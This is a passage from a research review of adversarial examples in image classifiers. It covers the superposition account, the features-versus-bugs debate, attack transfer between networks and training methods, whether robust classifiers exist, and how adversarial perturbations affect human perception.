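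The arrangement of the directions also determined how often attacks transferred between networks in this task. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs of neighbouring classes tended to occur together, separately trained networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rival accounts explain transfer by shared patterns in the data, without reference to packing.

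Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on real images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how far each successful perturbation moved the score of every class other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the final layer's overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The correlation for two dimensions is high partly because such a narrow layer leaves few ways to move from one class towards another.

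The overlaps in the final layer had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. Widening the CIFAR-10 layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Among images the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

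Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly constant accuracy under attack as a sign that the weakness is not just due to a lack of capacity. The result is also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause, because removing most of that overlap hardly helped. The experiment did not measure features in earlier layers, which may still overlap.

The pattern can also appear without a bottleneck. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the CIFAR-10 network's activations to about 6 effective dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79. With the ordinary penalty used in the main experiments, the activations had about 29 effective dimensions and the correlation was 0.14. So for a normally trained network, the final layer's overlaps predict little about an attack.

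### Other causes, and the dispute over width and depth

Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s has no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet it misclassified 99% of attacked digits. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis make the larger claim partly because superposition could explain many known facts, including the noise-like look of perturbations, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, and networks' ability to learn from relabelled adversarial images. Other theories explain several of the same facts, so the claim needs direct evidence.

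The direct test would be to change only the superposition in a real vision network and measure robustness, but nobody has done this. Shi and colleagues judge that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but they consider it unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks.

Experiments on the shape of networks provide some indirect evidence against this view. In an online debate about the results of Elhage and colleagues, one critic argued that narrow layers should have more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and found that deep, narrow networks were more robust for the same amount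 of computation. *Robust Principles* (2023) likewise favours a lower ratio of width to depth than that of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network.

Another participant replied that the superposition view doesn't predict this, because two networks that learn the same features with the same number of units should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that if two layers carry the same amount of information about an image, the narrower one must hold more of it per unit.

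That answer assumes that narrow and wide layers carry the same information. A deep network can discard information step by step, and a narrow layer may store fewer features instead of packing them more tightly. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that reducing the width or depth of the later layers improved robustness up to a point, which would fit a network that stores fewer features. This result is evidence against the simple rule that narrower networks are more fragile, but it is weak evidence about superposition itself, because the experiments didn't measure how many features each layer stored.

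## Do the perturbations carry information about the target class?

When an attack makes a network label a picture of a dog "frog", the perturbation may contain a pattern that real frogs also have, or it may only exploit a quirk of that network's weights that has nothing to do with frogs. Researchers call the attack a "feature" if real frogs share the pattern and a "bug" if they don't, terms taken from the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues.

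### What each view predicts

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a bug with a network that puts a large weight on a quantity unrelated to the class of real photographs. An attacker can raise the quantity slightly to get the answer "cat" and lower it slightly to get "dog". A second network, trained on the attacked images labelled with the attacker's target classes, would rely on the same quantity and do no better than chance on real photographs. If the attack had instead changed a pattern that distinguishes real cats from real dogs, the second network should classify real photographs fairly well.

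The two views also differ on whether perturbations should transfer between networks. Other accurate networks probably use the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation made of those patterns should push them towards the same wrong class. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network's random starting weights should have no effect on a network with different starting weights.

Training a network on perturbed images and testing it on natural ones checks directly whether the perturbations contain patterns useful for classifying real images. Transfer between networks is a weaker test, because networks can share a weakness that has no counterpart in real images. For example, two networks that pack their features in the same arrangement have the same interference between features.

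### Perturbations that fool only one network

Ordinary PGD does not distinguish between features and bugs, since it follows any direction that lowers the loss. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that avoids whatever networks have in common. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network $f$ to attack, and ten more ResNet18s, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, from new random starting weights. For an image with true label $y$ and target class $t$, the attack minimises

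$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

within the usual budget. The first term pulls $f$ towards the target class, and the sum keeps the other ten networks on the correct answer.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which every training image is perturbed towards the next class on the list and labelled as that class. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm.

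| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network, same target | Trained on the perturbed images: correct class on normal test images | Trained on the perturbed images: next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

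The new attack worked almost as well as PGD on the network it targeted but hardly ever on another network. A network trained on its images learned almost nothing about the true classes. Its accuracy was 2.5%, below the 10% that guessing would give, because it learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations and called dogs frogs, as a person who studied the same images and labels would.

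The low score may also come from the attack's objective, because its sum rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident of the true class. The perturbation may therefore strengthen the fragile patterns of the original class, and a network trained on the perturbed images would link those patterns with the wrong label. Nakkiran mentions an alternative that subtracts the other networks' gradient towards the target class. It worked well for small budgets, but the objective above was easier to optimise for larger ones.

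A replication by Crawford and colleagues removes most of this doubt. They used Nakkiran's attack to perturb images towards random classes, so neither the visible content nor any strengthened pattern of the original class could predict the label. A network trained on these images scored 11.3% on normal CIFAR-10 test images, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for one trained on ordinary PGD images. The perturbations contained almost no information about the target class that a new network could use.

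### The reply from Ilyas and colleagues

Engstrom and colleagues, who also wrote the original paper, accepted Nakkiran's result. They agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, and noted that earlier theory had already derived some from overfitting and from concentration of measure. Their original claim was only that useful fragile patterns exist and cause at least part of the weakness. If that is right, removing every bug from a network would still leave it open to attack.

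They also thought the result supported their explanation of transfer. In the original paper, network designs that learned more from the next-class set were also easier to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer, and models don't learn from them. When they added these perturbations to the plot, the new point fell close to the existing trend line.

Nakkiran had also suggested that ordinary PGD might leak visible evidence into the training set. An attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the next-class set controls for such leaks, and that their own network had followed the perturbations more often than the visible content. But when Nakkiran used ordinary PGD with the L-infinity budget, his network followed the visible content more often than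 the perturbation, 40.4% to 23.7%. Still, 23.7% is well above chance, and visible evidence tied to the wrong label cannot explain it.

Other replications found the same effect at different strengths. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy from the next-class set. On CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues got 42.8% with L2 perturbations, 51.5% with L-infinity perturbations and 16.8% when the attack could change only a few pixels. On MNIST, the next-class set gave 38.4%, 10.3% and 0.71% for the same three kinds of perturbation. How much a new network learns depends heavily on the dataset and the norm.

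### Learning from wrong labels without perturbations

Another possible explanation is that the second network learns about the first network rather than about the data. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and relabelled the training images with its predictions. He then removed every image the network had labelled correctly, leaving 18,768 unmodified images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

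Wallace explains this as a form of distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. A trained network's wrong labels are not random, so a set of them contains information about how that network classifies. The images can even come from a different task. Wallace used an MNIST classifier to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly, and 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of digits.

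The second network could be accurate on real photographs just by copying the first, which is accurate, even if the perturbations contained no real patterns. In a two-dimensional example, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, so there was no real pattern to learn, and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

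Engstrom and colleagues had three answers:

- Their experiments worked across different network designs, so the second network could not be recovering the first one's weights. At most it recovered the same features, which is what they had claimed.
- A large network has too many possible settings for a set of matching answers to pin it down. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.
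- Every image in Nakkiran's training set also matches the attacked network's answer, yet training on that set does not reproduce the network's behaviour on real images.

The comparison with Nakkiran's images is the most persuasive of these. Both sets consist of images that fool the first network, labeled with that network's answers, but they differ in what the perturbations contain. If copying were the whole explanation, a second network should learn about equally well from either set. But given Wallace's experiments, a network's success at learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the useful information is something people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that Wallace's half-trained network may have called a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, which is a real and visible but unreliable clue.

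If someone perturbed every training image towards the next class on the list but left the correct labels in place, pictures labelled "dog" would contain faint but useful frog patterns, and a network trained on them would learn to call real frogs dogs. Nakkiran points out that this follows from the original next-class result by renaming the labels. By that reasoning, changes of L2 length 0.5 to the CIFAR-10 training images would make a network give the previous class for 43.7% of normal test images.

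### Black squares, white squares and wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which, he argues, the data contain no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (every value 1) or all black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A rule that checks the sign of the average pixel value recovers the true colour under any change smaller than 0.9 per value.

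He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01, little more than one step on a scale from 0 to 255, was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Wrong labels matter so much because a mislabeled image lies close to correctly labeled ones. A typical white image is about 111 away from a typical black one in L2 distance, but two white images are only about 4.5 apart. To fit a white image labeled "black", the network has to change its answer within the shorter distance, so its score has to become far steeper. Without the pixel noise, all white images would be identical and no network could fit both labels.

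This is a bug in the strict sense, since the steep directions depend on which training images have wrong labels. The example also shows how much the answer depends on the definition of a feature. Nakkiran calls the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, because any robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For instance, one can take the average brightness and add a large multiple of a quantity that is zero in every image in the dataset. The sum predicts the label perfectly, but a tiny change to an image can reverse the prediction.

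Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, which another commentator, Gabriel Goh, had also pointed out, but they argue that their experiment rules them out. An attack on such a twin would change only the useless part and leave the brightness alone. In the next-class set, brightness would then be paired with the wrong label, and a new network trained on that set would fail on normal images, which did not happen with real networks.

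Real datasets contain some wrong labels, though far fewer than one in ten. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, and found that robustly trained networks do not fit some of these labels during training. In their theory and experiments, fitting wrong labels causes adversarial vulnerability. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust, however, so label noise can explain only part of the weakness.

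### How often ordinary attacks use shared patterns

Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist, but not how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues measured this. They attacked a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and showed the results to four copies of the network, trained in the same way from different random seeds. For an original image $x$ of class $y$ and a perturbed image $x'$ that the attacked network assigns to class $t$, they calculated

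$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\ \bar f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}} ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of the four copies and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. The divisor $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the predictions for natural images of class $y$ and those for natural images of class $t$. A score of 1 means that the copies react to the perturbation as if a real image of the other class had replaced the original. A score near 0 means that they hardly react, so the perturbation mostly exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

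To check that low scores pick out a different kind of perturbation, they made adversarial images at 16/255 with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's attack. They then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as they had done with the training images. The attacked network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the PGD images, but to only 3.9% of the images from Nakkiran's attack. It gave 85.7% of the Nakkiran images their correct label again. A slight shift of the picture therefore usually undoes bugs of this kind.

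The main measurements used a 100-step targeted PGD attack and counted only attacks that changed the network's answer. The table gives the share of these attacks with a score below 0.10, for ordinary training and for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
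|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network left the shared patterns nearly unchanged at the smallest perturbation budget, but almost none did at 8/255. On street-number images (SVHN), the share of such attacks fell similarly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

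The 64.3% applies only to the images on which the attack succeeded at 1/255, about a third of the total, so it represents roughly a fifth of all images. The network probably found many of these hard to begin with. A small change to a real pattern could push such an image across one network's boundary while barely moving the average of four others, and the score would then be low even though the pattern was real. The share also depends on the cut-off, falling to 23.1% with a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.10. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous scale.

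The 0.2% at 8/255 is compatible with Nakkiran's result, because the two attacks select different perturbations. At the same budget, Nakkiran found perturbations that hardly ever transferred for nearly every image. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the classifier's answer has changed, and with a large budget it can alter the patterns that all the networks use. Crawford and colleagues suggest that these patterns dominate the gradient because they shaped the loss during training. Nakkiran's attack penalizes changes to these patterns, so it finds bugs that PGD misses. The 0.2% therefore describes only the perturbations PGD selects, and many more bugs may lie within the budget.

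### Removing the bugs leaves the fragile patterns

SAM provides a test of what happens when a training method targets only one of the two weaknesses. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v, x, y)\Big],$$

which looks like the objective of adversarial training, except that the worst-case change $v$ applies to the weights and not to the image. Training therefore favours weights around which the loss stays low. Crawford and colleagues had plotted the loss around a few adversarial images and found that the low-scoring ones lay in sharp, narrow dips, while the loss around the high-scoring ones was about as flat as around natural images. They expected SAM to remove the narrow dips.

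At 1/255, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. Multiplying the figures in the table gives a rough breakdown. Low-scoring attacks succeeded on about 21% of all images with ordinary training and about 6% with SAM, while higher-scoring attacks rose from about 12% to about 15%. The whole improvement therefore came from a drop in successful low-scoring attacks, the ones that exploit bugs.

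Earlier researchers had proposed that SAM works like adversarial training and steers networks towards more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest change that fools a network when the attack follows the gradients of copies of that network, so that the attack has to use patterns they share. This change averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) with both ordinary training and SAM, but 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. SAM left the fragile patterns as fragile as before, and its network failed as badly as the ordinary one against changes of 8/255. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' reply that getting rid of bugs does not get rid of adversarial examples.

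Adversarial training helped against both weaknesses. The adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, and perturbations had to reach about 32/255 before almost all successful attacks changed the shared patterns.

The same measure helps explain why ordinary training on the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues gives so little protection at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that it gave only 2.0% accuracy at that size, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. At 3/255, the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%. One possible explanation is that the edited images contain no fragile patterns but do nothing to prevent bugs. If so, most successful attacks at 8/255 should have low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10.

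Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned fragile patterns from images meant to exclude them. As a further check, they used this network to build another "robust" set by the same procedure. The new images looked like their random starting pictures, as images made with an ordinary network do, and showed little of their labeled class. A robust feature such as the outline of a wing may consist of many small details that are individually fragile. Including the outline in a training set can't force a network to use it as a whole.

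This argument has a gap. The score measures what networks trained in the same way have in common. If the comparison networks also learned from the edited images, as the set-up implies, some of the shared patterns could be traces of the editing that do not occur in real photographs.

### Transfer between network designs

Copies of a network that differ only in their random seed are the easiest case for transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested transfer across a wide range of ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They prepared attacks on four small networks and used them against eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack was a variant of PGD designed to transfer, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy remaining on 2,000 images, so lower numbers mean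 better transfer.

| Attack prepared on | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained network | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks prepared on adversarially trained networks transferred better to both kinds of target. They were especially damaging to other adversarially trained networks, which classify roughly 59 to 69% of unmodified images correctly. Those networks had trained against changes of only 2/255, so the attacks, at 16/255, were far larger than they had learned to resist.

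Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same recognisable parts of an object. They base this on maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. For an ostrich, an adversarially trained network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, and an ordinary one to feather texture and background. A few maps are weak evidence for the explanation, but the transfer results don't depend on them. Those results also complicate the link that Engstrom and colleagues drew between transfer and fragile patterns. Perturbations transfer when they change something that many networks use, which can be a visible shape as well as an invisible pattern.

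Attacks on ordinary networks transferred mainly to networks of similar design. They transferred easily from a small DenseNet to a larger one, and from a small vision transformer to a larger one. Earlier work by Mahmood and colleagues had also found strong transfer within families of networks and weak transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Different designs may learn different fragile patterns from the same photographs, or more of the perturbation may be specific to one design than the feature view suggests.

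If the perturbations also fool classifiers that learn no features of their own, that would be good evidence that the patterns belong to the images. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, 2026) attacked a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting images on classifiers whose only input is a histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each part of a picture. At a perturbation size of 4/255, one-step attacks caused a relative drop of 16.6% to 59.1% in these classifiers' accuracy. The same attacks reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 90% to about 77%.

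These drops are hard to interpret because Hsain and colleagues measured them on the classifiers' training images. One of the support vector machines scored 74.3% on those images but 33.4% in cross-validation, so it had largely memorised them, and any disturbance might have hurt it. A linear version had memorised very little (42.0% in training against 41.3% in cross-validation) and still fell to 27.4%, which is better evidence. But without a comparison with random noise of the same size, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the direction of the perturbation.

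PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy to about 1%, compared with 18% for the one-step method, but it transferred less well to every other classifier they tested. They suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation to details of the attacked network that other classifiers do not share.

### Patterns that depend on the training objective

All the networks so far learned from labelled images. If fragile patterns are real properties of photographs, a network that learns without labels might be expected to find them useful too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves:

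- Contrastive learning gives similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of one picture and different descriptions to different pictures.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of a picture.
- A diffusion model removes noise from a picture.

They built "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10 with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues and trained a network on each version with each method. They then used the labels to train a linear classifier on each network's internal representations and tested it on normal images. To measure the relative usefulness of the features, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images.

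Across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest relative usefulness was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Contrastive learning alone gave 0.791 and 0.433. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust features kept 0.645 of their usefulness under supervised training but only 0.141 under a diffusion model. The robust features kept 0.880 under supervised training and 0.861 under the diffusion model.

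Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a label. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because non-robust features helped supervised networks classify normal test photographs, which do not contain a planted mark.

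Self-supervised training also gives a network little reward for learning these patterns. In the non-robust set, the pattern that matches a picture's label is faint, but supervised training rewards a network for finding it. A method that fills in missing patches does better by representing what is plainly visible, which in this set is unrelated to the label. The low scores may therefore mean that these methods miss the patterns, which could still predict the label. The methods also kept some of their accuracy. For a method that is 80% accurate with the original images, a score of 0.307 corresponds to about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

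The transfer tests support the same conclusion as the usefulness scores. Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Part of this gap comes from how the attack works. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive training task with all its usual components, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that only pushed the network's description of the image away from the original reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and one aimed at the classification itself reduced it to 0.8%.

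Self-supervised networks have different fragile patterns from supervised ones, but they are no safer from attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared a supervised network with DINO, which learns without labels, each with a linear classifier on top. Under attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 34.5% for the supervised network and from 75.3% to 34.2% for DINO.

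An attacker can optimise some perturbations to work across different data, models and tasks. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that a single universal perturbation for CLIP can work across all three.

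## Can image classifiers be made robust?

Today's classifiers are vulnerable either because of the networks and how people train them, or because no rule can label natural photographs correctly under every small change. If no such rule exists, a better network would not solve the problem. Concentration theorems show that robust classifiers are impossible for some idealised distributions, but real image classes appear too localised for those theorems to apply. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in image datasets, human vision and past attempts to build robust networks.

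### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. For each training image in four standard datasets, they found the nearest one with a different label, using the L-infinity distance. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each dataset on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

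| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

A simple robust rule for these images is to give every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. An image that moves by less than half the smallest distance between classes is still nearer to its original than to any image of another class, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, this holds for changes of up to 27 steps out of 255, more than three times the usual 8. Yang and colleagues proved the general version, which uses an input's distances to whole classes instead of to a sample of images from them.

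The rule requires knowing the whole of each class in advance. A learner with only the training images can copy the label of the nearest one, but this works poorly on new photographs of objects. Yang and colleagues also found that no CIFAR-10 test image came within 0.220 of a training image from another class, which suggests that new photographs, too, rarely come very close to images from another class. But a new photograph that is far from the other classes can still be far from the training images of its own class.

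The L-infinity norm also makes separation easy. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 54 steps apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. If photographs of two different dogs are usually that far apart as well, the same argument gives a robust rule even for labels assigned by coin toss, though nobody could learn that rule from examples.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formally distinguishes whether a robust classifier exists from whether one can be learned. It describes a family of data distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% test accuracy. According to the paper, these two facts together do not imply that a robust classifier can be learned.

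Suppose each input has 20 strong values, each either 1 or −1, and one faint value. Each of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of strong values has a random label, 1 or −1, and the faint value is always 0.01 times that label. A classifier that uses only the faint value is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.05 can flip the faint value's sign. A robust classifier has to ignore the faint value and determine the label from the strong values. Such a classifier exists, but 50,000 training examples cover fewer than 5% of the patterns. On the remaining patterns, no learner can expect robust accuracy above 50%.

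People learn to recognise objects from examples, so photographs are unlikely to be as bad as this. The measured distances rule out one pessimistic explanation, that the classes in these benchmarks are too close together for the usual perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reached a similar conclusion by another method, finding no unavoidable robust error on standard datasets at typical budgets.

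### Data with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the most accurate possible classifier for real photographs, so a trained network could be fragile because accuracy requires it or because training failed to find a better classifier. To distinguish these explanations, Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made images from distributions they knew exactly. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new images from the models. Each model approximates a curved manifold with many flat patches, each blurred by a little noise. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the most accurate one possible, computes how probable an image is under each class and picks the class with the higher probability. It was nearly 100% accurate on all the datasets they built, twelve of faces and three of digits.

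Whether the optimal classifier is also robust depends on how the noise compares between the classes. Suppose a single measurement has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the first class and 1 in the second. The optimal rule assigns a value to the first class if it lies within about 0.0037 of zero, and it is right more than 99.8% of the time. But a change of less than 0.01 takes almost any member of the first class across the boundary. Richardson and Weiss proved that the optimal classifier is vulnerable in the same way in any number of dimensions when one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other has a large variance in that direction. If the noise is equally small in every patch of both classes, the optimal classifier withstands nearly any change shorter than half the smallest distance between the classes' patches.

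They made both kinds of dataset. With equal noise, fooling the optimal classifier on male and female faces took a change with an average L2 length of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. After they added one broad, noisy component to each class, an average length of 0.9 was enough, and the altered faces looked almost the same as the originals.

They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the equal-noise datasets, where the most accurate classifier is also robust. The networks were accurate and fragile on all fifteen. For smiling faces, the average successful change had these lengths:

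| Classifier | Average L2 length of a successful change |
|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial basis function | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

Using wider or deeper networks, or up to a million training images, brought no significant improvement. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier. The support vector machine with a radial basis function, which compares a new image with stored training images, did far better on the same data, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why the networks failed.

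This is strong evidence that training can miss a robust classifier even when one would be just as accurate. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because Richardson and Weiss chose the equal noise that makes the optimal classifier robust. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machine was again harder to fool than the network, but its accuracy was 7% lower on average. The evidence that the support vector machine is robust is also only that attacks failed to find smaller changes that fool it, whereas a theorem supports the robustness of the optimal classifier.

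### How robust human vision is

The robustness of human vision is hard to test because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. Researchers instead alter images to fool neural networks and show those images to people, so every such study relies on a transfer attack.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task hard enough for small effects to appear. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32/255. The researchers computed them against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitated the blurring of the human eye. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside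 down, which hardly affected networks.

Most participants were less accurate with the adversarial pictures than with the controls: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards one of them. They chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbations did more than degrade the picture.

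*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same group sizes, apparently using the same data. The attacked pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). When 50 other people classified cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% for attacked pictures and 8.9% for controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may come from perturbations covering up important parts of the picture.

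Their main experiments used smaller perturbations and no time limit. In one of them, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they had to say which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the cleaner picture could not explain the results. Averaged over budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

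The effect was real but small. At 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make it. Even at 16/255, people made few mistakes when naming what a picture showed. Still, the bias suggests that the perturbations contain some information about the target class that is not specific to neural networks, which supports the view that they are partly made of real patterns.

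How often people and networks agree can depend heavily on which pictures and answer options researchers choose. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for these choices. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues note that this debate concerned images with obvious alterations or artificial shapes, whereas their own perturbations were subtle.

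Perturbations affect people much more when they are made for an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online participants animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations made for an ordinary network had almost no effect, while those made for an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not raise the rate. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

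A budget of 30 is large for a picture with 150,528 values. It allows a typical change of about 20 steps per value and is roughly 2.5 times the longest change permitted at 8/255. Ordinary networks fail on photographs of this size at 1/255, where the longest change is about 1.5. People are therefore far more robust than ordinary networks against every attack that researchers have tried on people. The gap is much smaller for adversarially trained networks, since people needed changes about twice as large as those that had the same effect on a second copy of the adversarially trained network.

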